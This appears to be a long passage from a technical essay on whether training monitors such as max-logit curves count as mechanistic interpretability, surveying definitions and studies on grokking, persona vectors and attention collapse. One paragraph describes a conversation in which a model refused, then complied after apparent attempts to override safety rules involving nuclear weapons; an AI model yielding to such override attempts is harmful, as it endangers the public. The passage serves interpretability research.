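The overall maximum barely changed, and the size of the query and key weights changed by less than 0.05 per cent. But some of the largest heads grew by up to 13 to 20 per cent, which the overall maximum did not show.

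Das and colleagues attribute the large values to attention-sink heads. Such heads are useful because a head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still attend somewhere. In this model, the large logits come from biases, constants that the attention layer adds to its queries and keys regardless of the text. These logits are a stable part of how the finished model works.

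Induction heads also have a resting position. Elhage and colleagues found that when the current token has not appeared before, an induction head attends to the first token in the text. The value vectors at resting positions are small, so the head moves little information. Its attention entropy can therefore be near zero both when it is copying and when it is idle.

An engineer who knows that these are sink heads has a reason to be careful with them. Applying K2's threshold of 100 to the one with the largest logits would divide all its logits by 48, and the head might then start attending to tokens it normally ignores. Das and colleagues avoided this in their comparison runs by giving each head its own limit, 10 per cent above the largest logit they saw in the first ten steps.

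Reverse engineering deserves only limited credit here, though. The best evidence that the logits were harmless was that they had stopped growing, which an engineer could see without knowing anything about sinks. The paper takes the idea of sink heads from earlier research and does not report a causal test on these heads.

Clipping also had mixed results. It made the paper's own training method worse but raised the score of a plainer version of Muon on a tool-use task from 69.1 to 73.2 per cent. It is unclear why clipping would help when the logits were barely growing.

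### What a circuit leaves out

A good account of a circuit can be just as uninformative about whether training is stable. For example, an induction head might give the matching token a logit of 8 and three other tokens a logit of 0. If its queries were multiplied by 100, the matching token's logit would rise to 800, but the head would still find the same token and copy the same information, and a researcher would describe the circuit in the same words.

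The two heads behave very differently in training. If a token has attention weight p, a small change in its logit changes the weight at a rate of p(1 − p). That rate is about 0.001 for the first head. For the second, it is so small that the computer would round it to zero, so training can no longer use these logits to change where the head attends. The circuit description omits the scale of the logits, much as the max logit omits which token the head attends to.

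Besides the scale, an engineer needs to know whether the logits will keep growing. That depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the size of the weights, and an explanation of how a finished model completes "Aunt Sally" covers none of these. McDougall and colleagues explained one attention head in unusual detail, but they say they do not know why training produces heads like it.

Research that follows circuits through training comes closer, but it has mostly had a different purpose. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 snapshots of each of their large models. These were enough to show roughly when induction heads formed, but a loss spike could easily start and finish between two snapshots.

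The two approaches also differ in coverage. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and McDougall and colleagues wrote a whole paper about one of them. The Kimi Team needed a reading for all 3,904 heads in K2 at every training step, because any of them might explode. No research group could study that many heads in the same detail during a training run.

So reverse engineering and summary numbers each provide knowledge that the other doesn't, even though both draw on the same weights and activations. A researcher who already understands a circuit can sometimes define a number that measures it and track that number during training, as Olsson and colleagues did when they scored every attention head for induction.

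## Whether the monitors meet published definitions of interpretability

Researchers define interpretability in several ways, and whether a training monitor qualifies depends on the definition. A logged max-logit curve, like the one the Kimi Team saw pass 1,000, is a measurement. A definition can exclude it and still cover an explanation, such as the claim that growing attention logits cause training to diverge, which Wortsman and colleagues tested.

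### Four uses of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe four ways in which researchers use the term "mechanistic interpretability":

- The narrow technical definition is "a technical approach to understanding neural networks through their causal mechanisms".
- The broad technical definition is "any research that describes the internals of a model, including its activations or weights".
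- The narrow cultural definition is "any research originating from the MI community", where MI stands for mechanistic interpretability.
- The broad cultural definition covers any research in the field of AI interpretability, especially on language models.

The list describes how people talk. It is not a set of recommended standards.

In this account, a causal mechanism is a function that turns causes into effects. Research meets the narrow technical definition if it discovers mechanisms that explain at least part of how a network gets from its input to its output, in terms of the representations in between. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the induction head as an example. Research would not qualify if it only prompted a model and read its answers, which involves no intermediate representations, or if it only showed that some activation tends to be high when the text mentions a city, which is a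 correlation.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image models. Most interpretability work on images at the time used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an output, and researchers were growing sceptical of them. Olah wanted a name that would distinguish the study of circuits from that work.

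Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition a year later: "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers". The organisers of a 2024 workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, used similar words and added that researchers often do this by examining weights and activations. Neither definition specifies which methods are acceptable. Saphra and Wiegreffe link this vagueness to the spread of the broad technical sense. They think this spread may have been inevitable, because nobody can reverse engineer a network without first looking inside it.

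But people can look inside a network without reverse engineering it, as the Kimi Team did with K2.

### A stricter definition and a looser one

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the kind of explanation it produces. A valid explanation has to meet four conditions:

- It is model-level, which means that it explains the neural network itself and not a larger system around it, such as a chatbot with a search tool.
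- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things that exist in the network. An account by Varma and colleagues that relies on a hypothesised measure of circuit efficiency arguably fails this condition.
- It is causal-mechanistic, which means that it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, which means that some observation could show it to be wrong.

The causal-mechanistic condition is the most demanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with statistical relevance, where X explains Y if knowing X changes the probability of Y, or P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y). Hot weather is statistically relevant to ice-cream sales, but that fact doesn't explain how heat leads people to buy ice cream. Explanations by purpose (the heart is for pumping blood) and by general law do not qualify either.

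A much looser definition comes from a 2023 discussion of H3, a language-model design that interpretability work had inspired. One commenter distinguished mechanistic interpretability from interpretability in a broad sense, and described the latter as using "non-input-output modalities of model interaction" to "better predict or describe" how models behave. This includes roughly any method that serves that purpose other than feeding a model inputs and reading its outputs.

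Here is how the curve and the claim fare under each definition:

| Definition | Logged max-logit curve | Claim that growing logits cause divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | No. It records a value and identifies no cause. | Arguable. Experiments support a causal link, but the claim is mostly about training, not about how an input becomes an output. |
| Broad technical | Yes, if it is part of research. Attention logits are activations. | Yes. It describes what activations do during training. |
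| Narrow cultural | No. Training engineers logged it. | No. The researchers who tested it were studying training stability. |
| Broad cultural | Probably not. Teams present it as a training tool. | Probably not. Its proponents present it as research on training. |
| Reverse engineering (Elhage and colleagues) | No. Heads that do different things can have the same curve. | No. It leaves open what any head computes. |
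| Four conditions (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | No. A measurement is not an explanation. | No, though it comes close. It is ontic and falsifiable, but it has causal gaps and depends partly on the optimizer. |
| Broad sense in the 2023 comment | Yes, if a loss spike counts as model behavior. Engineers use the curve to predict spikes. | Yes, on the same condition. It helps people predict which runs will fail. |

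### Why the curve fails the strict definitions

The curve fails the strict definitions because they all require an explanation of the network, and a series of numbers is not an explanation. An engineer can conclude from the curve that a run is in danger, and that conclusion could be false, but it rests on statistical relevance, which is enough for an alarm. In the experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, runs with very high readings were more likely to diverge.

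Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define an explanation as faithful to a model to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer match the model's real ones. This is stricter than requiring the right final answer, because two different algorithms can give the same answer. The account of induction heads predicts something about intermediate activations, namely what the first of the two heads writes into the residual stream. A max-logit curve predicts no activations, so there is nothing to compare with the model's.

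One objection is that interpretation comes in degrees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that someone who only wants to monitor or steer a model may be satisfied with a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They do not apply this idea to training monitors, but if one did, a max logit would be an interpretation of an attention head at very low precision.

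The max logit is hard to treat as a less precise account of what a head does. A precise account might be that the head attends from a name to the word that followed the same name earlier, and copies that word. A less precise account would be that it copies earlier text. Simplifying further never produces "its largest logit is 400". Measuring the logit more exactly, as 400.27, doesn't get closer to the copying account either, because the logit's size doesn't describe what the head attends to or copies.

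### Why the claim about divergence comes closer

The claim that growing logits cause divergence is an explanation, and it has causal evidence behind it. In outline, the chain is:

query and key weights grow → logits grow → the softmax gives nearly all the weight to one token → the head can no longer correct itself → the loss rises

Wortsman and colleagues intervened on an internal quantity when they fixed the max logit at chosen values, and the narrow technical definition requires this kind of intervention by including the word "causal". The claim would probably pass under the short wording of that definition alone.

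The doubt arises because Saphra and Wiegreffe mean mechanisms that carry a network from an input to an output, while most of the chain above describes how a network gets worse over thousands of training steps. Only the softmax step happens while the model processes a single text, and that step works the same way in every head.

The four conditions give a similar result. Attention logits are real quantities in the model, so the claim is ontic. It is also clearly falsifiable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a counterexample to the crudest version, that any model with a max logit above 1,000 will fail.

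The model-level condition is harder to meet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to understand the network in isolation, specifically why it gives the probabilities it does. The Kimi Team's hypothesis about growing weights relies on how the Muon optimizer updates a matrix, but the optimizer is not part of the network and plays no role once training ends. The chain also has gaps, because the reason the weights grow is still a hypothesis and the last step goes straight from trouble in a few heads to the failure of the whole model.

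Circuit explanations, such as the copy-suppression account, also have gaps, so it would be unfair to put too much weight on the gaps here. The difference in subject matter is a better reason for leaving the claim out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability researchers want to explain how networks generalise, meaning how they use regularities in the training data to handle unseen data. An account of divergence explains why a network stopped learning, regardless of what it had learned by then.

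### How much the broad technical definition lets in

Nearly every number in a training log meets the broad technical definition of interpretability. Activation norms, attention entropies and max logits all describe activations, and the statistic of recent weight changes that Huang and colleagues used describes weights.

It is less clear whether gradients count as internals. The definition lists activations and weights after the word "including", which suggests that they are examples and that other internals could qualify. The training code computes gradients by working backwards through the network, so in some sense they come from inside it. But a gradient exists only in relation to a loss, and a finished model that is answering questions has no loss. If gradients do count, then tracking the overall gradient norm, which is very common in machine learning, is mechanistic interpretability.

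The loss stays outside either way, because it depends only on the model's predictions and the correct tokens. K2-Horizon's automatic monitor tracked the loss, so it would not count as interpretability. The same team's checks of the gradient norm for signs of a coming spike would count, provided gradients are internals. DeepSeek's engineers would have begun doing interpretability when they moved from V4's loss curve to its activations. These results are odd because, in each case, the same job would count as interpretability or not depending on which metric the team was checking.

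Taken literally, the definition even covers the statement "Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters", since it describes a model's weights. Nobody would call that an interpretability finding, so people who use the broad sense must have in mind some limit that the wording leaves out.

The word "research" imposes one limit, because a dashboard that an engineer watches overnight is hardly research, even though a paper that plots the same number is. That distinction is a weak basis for spillover accounting, since the dashboard may be what lets the engineer save the training run.

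The commenter's 2023 wording is stricter in one respect, because it includes a purpose. A parameter count in a technical report does little to help predict how a model will behave, and the same is true of a max logit that a team logs but never looks at. A max logit that warns of a loss spike does help, as does the curve that Wortsman and colleagues used to predict instability in a larger model.

Whether these cases qualify depends on what "behavior" means. The same comment discussed how researchers might study language models' awareness of their own situation, so the commenter probably meant what a model does when it receives a prompt. A loss spike is the behavior of a training run. The word could cover both, but the commenter gave no sign of intending that.

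### What the narrow definitions leave out besides monitors

The narrow technical definition excludes monitors, but it also excludes a lot of work that most people in the field would call interpretability.

Probing is the clearest example. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe early studies in which probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, which strongly suggests that the results came partly from what the probes themselves had learned.

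Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three tests for whether an activation pattern really represents a property, and they show what a probe lacks:

1. The pattern carries information about the property, so a probe can detect it.
2. The model uses that information, so removing it makes the model worse at the relevant task.
3. The pattern can be wrong. If a researcher inserts the information where it does not belong, the model becomes more likely to treat the input as having the property.

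Probing alone covers only the first of these tests. The other two require interventions like those in the aunt and banana experiments. Sparse autoencoders also cover only the first test until someone intervenes on the features they find, and Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this kind of checking takes a lot of resources. By 2019, some researchers had found correlations between attention maps and grammar in a language model, and others had found causal evidence of a link. Only the causal work would meet the narrow technical definition.

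Some researchers would go further and reserve the term for explanations that cover the complete causal path from a model's input to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early work in the field, including induction heads. A full account of how a model continues "ABABA" would also have to explain how the model recognises the text as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the right token to predicting B.

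If a tally excludes monitors such as max-logit curves because they make no causal claim, then to be consistent it must also exclude correlational probes and a good deal of work published as mechanistic interpretability (MI). Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that some of the papers they assign to the MI community fall outside both technical definitions.

A probe connects activations to something identifiable in the text, while a monitor's reading, such as a max logit of 400, has no such connection. None of the technical definitions above uses this difference. The strict ones exclude both probes and monitors, and the loose ones include both. An analyst who wants to count probes but not monitors will have to write and defend a new rule.

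### Sorting by author

The cultural definitions avoid these problems because they classify papers by who wrote them instead of by method. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the MI community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the associated AI alignment community. They assign a paper to an older community if its lead authors have close ties to interpretability research in natural language processing (NLP), which held its first dedicated workshop in 2018. Many engineers who keep training runs stable presumably belong to neither community.

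Under the narrow cultural definition, whether a plot counts as mechanistic interpretability can depend on who published it. Olsson and colleagues published loss curves from the training of their models, and those curves count even though a loss curve contains no information about a model's internals. K2's max-logit curve does contain such information, but it is excluded because it came from the Kimi Team rather than from Olsson and colleagues.

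Defining interpretability by a list of people sometimes works better than defining it by technique, though it sounds arbitrary. A funder who has paid a particular group of researchers, for example, may want to know everything that came of the money, whatever methods the group used. A definition by people would include the Kimi Team's monitor only if someone from the group had built or inspired it.

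The community's membership and methods also change over time. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Work that would once have looked out of place in the community may now come from one of its central teams. Saphra and Wiegreffe also write that the "mechanistic" label has gained money and prestige, which gives NLP researchers a reason to adopt it for work they were already doing. A tally based on papers that use the label could therefore grow from year to year without any change in the research.

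The broad cultural definition covers all research in the field of interpretability, so a person has to know whether monitoring belongs to that field before applying it. The definition therefore doesn't help decide whether monitors qualify.

### "Interpretability" and "mechanistic interpretability"

Monitoring aggregate activation statistics is not mechanistic interpretability under any definition that requires an explanation of what the network computes. It counts as interpretability only in the broad technical sense, which also includes parameter counts and, on one reading, gradient norms.

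"Interpretability" without the adjective is a broader term, so the case for including some of this work is stronger. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it at one point as "the process of understanding artificial neural networks using the scientific method". The research on growing logits fits that description well, because Wortsman and colleagues formed a hypothesis, intervened on the quantity they suspected, and predicted the result of a run they had not yet done. A curve that a team logs during an ordinary training run fits less well, because the team wants to finish the run and may learn nothing general about networks.

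Even here the answer is uncertain, because later in the same paper Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the goal of interpretability as finding out how a network computes over representations to produce useful answers. The research on logits does not explain how a network does this.

Some researchers distinguish mechanistic interpretability from other methods that use a model's internals. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, one participant is excited about research directions that make real use of a model's internals but are not mechanistic interpretability. Another expects that such methods exist but is not confident in any specific one. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* discusses Activation Oracles, which take a model's activations and answer questions about its internal states. The essay calls them "interp flavored" but "not obviously mechanistic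 explanations". Neither source discusses training monitors.

Discussions of capability spillover are less careful about which sense of "interpretability" they mean. The title of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* names the narrower field, but the post refers to "interpretability work" when it describes how research might lead to capability gains. The slip matters mainly when someone counts cases. The post reported no known attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. A reader who took "interpretability work" in the broad technical sense, with gradients as internals, could have offered gradient clipping as a counterexample. Clipping shrinks any gradient above a set size, and it was already a standard safeguard when the post appeared.

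The mismatch can distort an estimate in either direction. An analyst who includes K2's training fix in a total for mechanistic interpretability credits circuit researchers with a gain that came from an engineer's monitor. If the total is meant to cover all of interpretability but includes only circuit papers, it omits probes and every other method that uses a model's internals without reverse engineering them. An analyst who counts capability gains from monitors also has to count any safety benefits from them.

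## Cases that lie between a statistic and an explanation

A max-logit curve is clearly a statistic and an account of an induction head is clearly an explanation, but many published measurements are harder to classify. Some are a single number, like a max logit, but researchers built them from a circuit they had already explained. Others come from people who wanted to keep training stable and tested a cause as carefully as most circuit researchers do.

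Two questions help sort these cases. The first is whether the number depends on a mechanism that somebody has worked out. The second is whether the model learned that mechanism, such as a way of copying names, or whether it comes from how training and computer arithmetic work, such as how rounding errors build up. No published definition of interpretability combines the questions in this way, although the stricter ones touch on both.

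### A loss curve built from a known algorithm

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, and quite suddenly, gets new examples right. The main model was a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to get the rest right.

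They then reverse engineered the finished network. It places each number on a circle, using sines and cosines, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For inputs a and b, its score for a possible answer c is approximately

score(c) = the sum of α_k · cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where each α_k is a constant. When c is the right answer, all five cosines equal 1 and reinforce each other. When c is wrong, they have different values and partly cancel.

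This formula explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. The researchers also tested it by removing frequencies from the output. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70 per cent when they kept those five and removed all the others.

They used the algorithm to define two numbers that anyone can plot over a training run:

- Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output. It falls as the network develops the algorithm.
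- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are missing. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

The ordinary training and test losses were flat between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Excluded loss rose during this time and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was building the algorithm well before its test performance jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. The researchers attribute the jump to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training and by then was clearing out the memorised answers.

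Restricted loss is one number averaged over thousands of inputs, so it is as aggregated as any curve on an engineer's dashboard, but nobody could compute it without knowing the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also plotted the sum of the squared weights, which requires no knowledge of the algorithm. The sum fell smoothly while the circuit formed and steeply during the cleanup, so it was a fair guide to the phases of training. But it could not have shown that the network was replacing memorised answers with trigonometry.

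The researchers acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that the measures apply only to small networks on this one task and cannot predict when the jump will come. They also took the key frequencies from the finished network, so they already knew the outcome of the run they were analyzing.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) measures patterns that tend to appear in the weights, because an exact analysis of other kinds of modular arithmetic was difficult. One measure describes how few frequencies dominate, and it is a good guide to progress in addition. Another describes whether the weights lean towards sines or cosines, and it is a good guide to progress in multiplication. Both describe something the network has learned, but their link to grokking is a correlation.

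### Generic statistics on the same task

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the same modular addition task with 40 random seeds to find out why some runs learned to generalise thousands of epochs before others. At each checkpoint they computed 14 statistics of the weights, including norms, means and variances. These summarise weights rather than activations, but they are as generic as an activation norm, and computing them requires no knowledge of circles or frequencies.

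The researchers fitted these statistics with a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states and estimates how training moves between them. The fastest runs went straight from the starting state to the state with low loss, while slower runs passed through other states first. The routes differed mainly in the overall size of the weights, which dropped by 1.68 standard deviations on the fast route and by either 0.59 or 2.08 on the slower ones.

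The share of time that a run spent in each state accounted for 97.7 per cent of the variation in how long it took to generalise. The calculation uses the whole run, so it was not a forecast. The method had little to explain when training was already smooth. In a standard image-classification task, all 40 runs passed through the same states, and the time spent in each accounted for a statistically insignificant 9.4 per cent of the variation.

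Hu and colleagues then added normalisation layers and used smaller batches, two changes already known to stabilise training. The network learned addition about 30 times faster, a large gain though on a toy problem, and the differences between seeds disappeared. This result doesn't show that the "just right" drop in weight size causes fast learning, because the researchers changed the training setup, not the drop itself.

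The paper presents its method as "a new avenue for interpretability and training dynamics research". Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the paper, later co-wrote the survey of the four meanings of "mechanistic". A stronger reason to count this work as interpretability is that the researchers used the statistics to explain why runs differ, while the Kimi Team used a max-logit curve to get one run to the end. The statistics alone would not qualify it, since any engineer could log them. The researchers' explanation also covers the course of training, not how the network does addition.

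*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) fits a similar model to the weights of networks trained on successive periods of a changing data stream, in order to connect such states to what networks learn. Networks generalised better to test data from periods in the same state than to data from periods in a different state. The states therefore give some information about what the networks can do, but they don't explain how the networks do it.

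A number can also look like a discovery about learning when it isn't one. Wonsuk Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, proposes a monitor for attention heads called key incoherence. For a text of L tokens, it is

μ = L × (squared length of the longest key) / (sum of the squared lengths of all the keys)

The statistic equals 1 if all the keys have the same length and L if one key has all the length. The average was 1.5 across 5,888 heads in 16 trained language models of very different designs. But models with random weights also have a value of about 1.5, because normalisation layers make the vectors that enter each head similar in size. A value near 1.5 is therefore not evidence of what the model has learned. Computing a statistic on an untrained copy of the network is an easy way to check whether its value reflects training, and would be worth doing before calling the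 statistic a finding about the model.

### Why averaging is not the dividing line

One tempting rule is that engineers average over many tokens and interpretability researchers look at individual ones. Two lines of interpretability work break it.

Researchers at Anthropic described persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that goes with a character trait, such as flattery. *Persona Matters* (2026), which uses the method, describes how to find one:

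1. Write system prompts (background instructions to the model) that encourage the trait, and others that encourage its opposite.
2. Collect responses to both, and use another model to discard any that do not show the intended trait or do not make sense.
3. Average the activations in one layer over all the tokens of each response.
4. Average over the responses in each group, and subtract one group's average from the other's.

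To score a new activation vector a, a researcher projects it onto the resulting direction v:

score = (a · v) / (length of v)

An activation's projection onto a trait direction is a single number, like a norm, but it depends on which way the activation points. The vectors (3, −3, 3, −3) and (6, 0, 0, 0) have the same RMS norm. If the trait direction were (1, 0, 0, 0), the first vector's projection would be 3 and the second's would be 6.

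*The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies long conversations with three open models. It averages the activations over each response and projects the average onto the main direction along which the model's different roles vary. The projection often drifted away from the model's usual assistant role in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but mostly stayed near it in conversations about coding. An activation norm might also have drifted, but nobody would have known how to interpret the change.

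The label on a direction still needs checking. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports how well such directions separate responses with a given quality from those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A direction for impoliteness scored 0.98 at detecting contempt, but a direction for sycophancy scored only 0.57 at detecting responses that pushed back against the user. Researchers find both directions by comparing averages, so the method alone does not guarantee that a direction measures the quality it is named after.

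Persona vectors reflect what the model has learned, since they show where a trait appears in the activations, but they don't explain how the model produces it. Researchers also disagree about when to average. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) builds its trait directions from averaged responses, but argues against averaging over a response or a whole conversation when taking a reading, because this would give some parts the wrong weight.

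Persona vectors helped inspire a second method. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), persona vectors suggested that averaged activations can reveal abstract properties of a text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) therefore averages the residual stream over each turn of a conversation and trains a sparse autoencoder on the averages. It uses Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model whose attention sinks set off false alarms about the max logit.

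The average of many activation vectors is still a vector, with 3,584 entries in this model. The autoencoder describes it using at most a few hundred of 32,768 possible features. Averaging removes details that change from one word to the next and keeps what is common to most of the turn.

In one example, the model had named 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the right answer is 88). An ordinary autoencoder, which works on one token at a time, found features for digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged autoencoder found a feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. Der and colleagues picked their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast, but they also had a language model judge the two methods on 2,000 turns.

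| Task for the judge | Turn-averaged features | Ordinary features (strongest on any token) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the right turn from ten, using only its features | 73.9% correct | 95.0% correct |
| Choose the more complete description of a turn | Preferred in 79.7% of comparisons | Preferred in 20.3% |

Averaging loses information that identifies a particular text but makes the text's overall character easier to see. It also makes attribution graphs much smaller. The researchers estimate that the graph for a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens would need about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000.

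They used such a graph to study a conversation in which the model first refused a request, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The graph linked the nonsense to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and linked that feature to others for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. A graph built from ordinary features linked the nonsense to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which made little sense as causes.

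The researchers tested the links in 300 other conversations by pushing the activations slightly in the direction of one feature and measuring the change in another. The change nearly always had the sign the graph predicted, but its size matched the prediction less closely for turn-averaged features than for ordinary ones. Anthropic asks readers to treat its summary of the method as preliminary, but the interventions already provide more than correlational evidence.

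Whether a statistic counts as monitoring or interpretability depends more on what the researcher knew when choosing it than on whether it involves averaging or reduces everything to one number. Neither feature can separate the two, since restricted loss and persona scores are also single numbers. An activation norm treats all directions alike, while a persona score uses a direction that somebody has connected to a trait.

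### A monitor designed around a known fault

Stability researchers also use what they know about a mechanism to choose which numbers to monitor. Huang and colleagues propose first finding where a fault leaves a lasting mark in the model, then working out what that mark should look like, and only then designing a monitor for it.

Some teams monitor a router by measuring the cosine similarity between its weight vectors for different sub-networks, or experts, to detect experts that may have become redundant. But adding the same vector to every expert's weights can make the monitor show near-total redundancy without changing the router's behavior. For example, two experts with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), with a similarity of 0.995. For a token with the vector (2, 1), their scores change from 2 and 1 to 32 and 31. The difference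 is still 1, so the softmax still assigns them 0.73 and 0.27.

Published models also show a mismatch between router weight similarity and routing entropy. The router weights of GPT-OSS-120B have an average similarity of zero and those of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B about 0.5, yet both routers have an average entropy of 94.4 per cent of the maximum. Huang and colleagues therefore monitor entropy, which depends only on the routing. The max logit has a weakness similar to that of weight similarity.

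Their second monitor checks for a fault in the attention calculation. Qiu and Yao had earlier traced some training failures to rounding errors that keep pushing the weights in the same few directions. Such errors add up faster than random ones. If each step adds a steady error of 0.01 and a random error of about 1, the steady errors total 1 after 100 steps, while the random ones total about 10. After a million steps, the steady errors total 10,000 and the random ones about 1,000.

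If this account is right, the recent changes to the attention weights should become concentrated in a few directions. The researchers measured this using singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. One of their measures is the stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value. The stable rank is 1 if the matrix acts in one direction, and 50 if it acts equally in 50 directions.

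They created the fault by cutting the precision of two quantities in the attention calculation of their 8-billion-parameter model. In the most severe version, the code rounded every value down to a power of two, so 7.9 became 4. By step 15,000, the stable rank of the last 500 steps' weight changes was 51 per cent of its value in a healthy run. The stable rank of the weights themselves was 96 per cent of its healthy value, because the changes over 500 steps are small compared with the weights. The average size of the changes was 104 per cent of normal, so a monitor that logged only their norm would not have revealed the fault.

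This was about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, when the gradient norm was still falling and the model's score on a reasoning benchmark was still improving. The two monitors also helped locate the problem. At step 15,000, a measure of how the attention calculation was changing had fallen by about 13 per cent, but router entropy differed from the healthy run by less than 0.6 per cent.

The 4,000-step warning comes from a single run with a severe, artificial fault, and the paper does not mention repeating it with another random seed. The warning also depends on a comparison with a healthy run, because normal weight changes can be concentrated in a few directions too. A team that can afford only one full-length run has no matching healthy run to compare it with.

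Still, this number depends on a mechanism that the researchers worked out. They predicted what the fault would do to the weights and then observed it. But the mechanism is a property of computer arithmetic, so the monitor would work the same way whether the affected heads copied names or matched brackets.

### Removing the directions that grow

When low-precision arithmetic makes training collapse, the largest singular value of the query weights often grows enormously first. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* tests whether this growth drives the collapse or is a side effect.

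The main test used GPT-2 Small. The researchers rounded the gradients to a coarse four-bit grid, in some runs for weights throughout the model and in others only for the query and key weights. They ran each version with two random seeds, which makes four runs per condition. At every step, they treated the query and key weights in each layer as follows:

1. They found the three directions in which the weight matrix stretched vectors most.
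2. They removed the part of the optimizer's update that lay along those directions.
3. They scaled up the rest so that the update kept its original size.

The weights kept whatever they already had in those directions. Only the new growth was missing.

Any interference with the updates might have been enough for the treated runs to survive, so in the control runs the researchers removed an equal amount of energy from elsewhere in each update. In another set of runs, they removed three random directions.

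| Removed from each update | Largest singular value of the query weights | Collapsed within about 16,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The three leading directions | 11.1 to 15.4 | 0 of 4 |
| Equal energy from elsewhere | 237 to 491 | 2 of 4 |
| Three random directions | 425 to 613 | 4 of 4 |

The two control runs that survived were the ones with rounding only in the query and key weights. The researchers repeated that condition with four new seeds and twice as many steps, and all four runs collapsed. Simply shrinking the updates did not help either. In a model with 350 million parameters, two treated runs survived and two controls collapsed.

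The fault can begin outside the queries and keys. When the researchers moved the rounding to the MLP and value weights, the query weights still grew out of control and all four runs collapsed. With QK normalisation, none of the four runs collapsed. The researchers summarise this as "fault source is not failure channel", and their evidence for a cause is as direct as most evidence from circuit research.

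However, knowing the cause did not give the researchers a good warning sign. The largest singular value covers overlapping ranges in healthy runs and runs that later failed, and in some protected runs it reached 46.5 while training continued normally for 60,000 steps. The researchers instead switched on QK normalisation when an average of each query's largest attention logit passed 30. Nanda and colleagues likewise could not predict when grokking would happen, even with a full understanding of the algorithm.

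The trigger also went off in a run with no added fault, whose unprotected twin passed 30 and never collapsed. Although this was a false alarm, switching on normalisation unexpectedly lowered the final validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) to 3.37, compared with 3.60 for the twin. There was only one run of each kind, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The study also shows what summary numbers can miss in stability work. It took the error from a collapsing run and scrambled its signs, which left two standard measures of the error's size the same to three decimal places. In a related experiment, all five runs with the original error collapsed, and none of the four with scrambled signs did. The difference was whether the errors kept the same sign from one step to the next, which a measurement at a single step cannot show.

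The models were small, the researchers introduced the faults themselves, and each condition had only two seeds. The timing of a collapse also depends on the hardware setup. With eight GPUs, the query weights grew uncontrollably, but the loss did not collapse within the steps tested. Nobody established what the leading directions represent. They overlapped only partly between the two versions of the fault (0.40 and 0.32, where 1 means identical), so the "channel" is a place in the network where problems concentrate, not a feature.

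### A scale from bare reading to tested mechanism

The cases can be ranked by how much is known about the mechanism behind the statistic. The mechanism's subject belongs in a separate column, because work on either subject can rank at the top.

| What is known about the number | About what the model has learned | About training or arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Bare reading: no established link to anything else | Activity of an autoencoder feature that nobody has labelled | Activation norm in a routine log |
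| Association: it goes with a trait, a pattern or an outcome | Persona scores; Fourier patterns in modular arithmetic | Hu and colleagues' training states |
| Derived: a known mechanism determines what to measure | Induction scores in Olsson and colleagues' largest models | Huang and colleagues' monitors for attention and routing |
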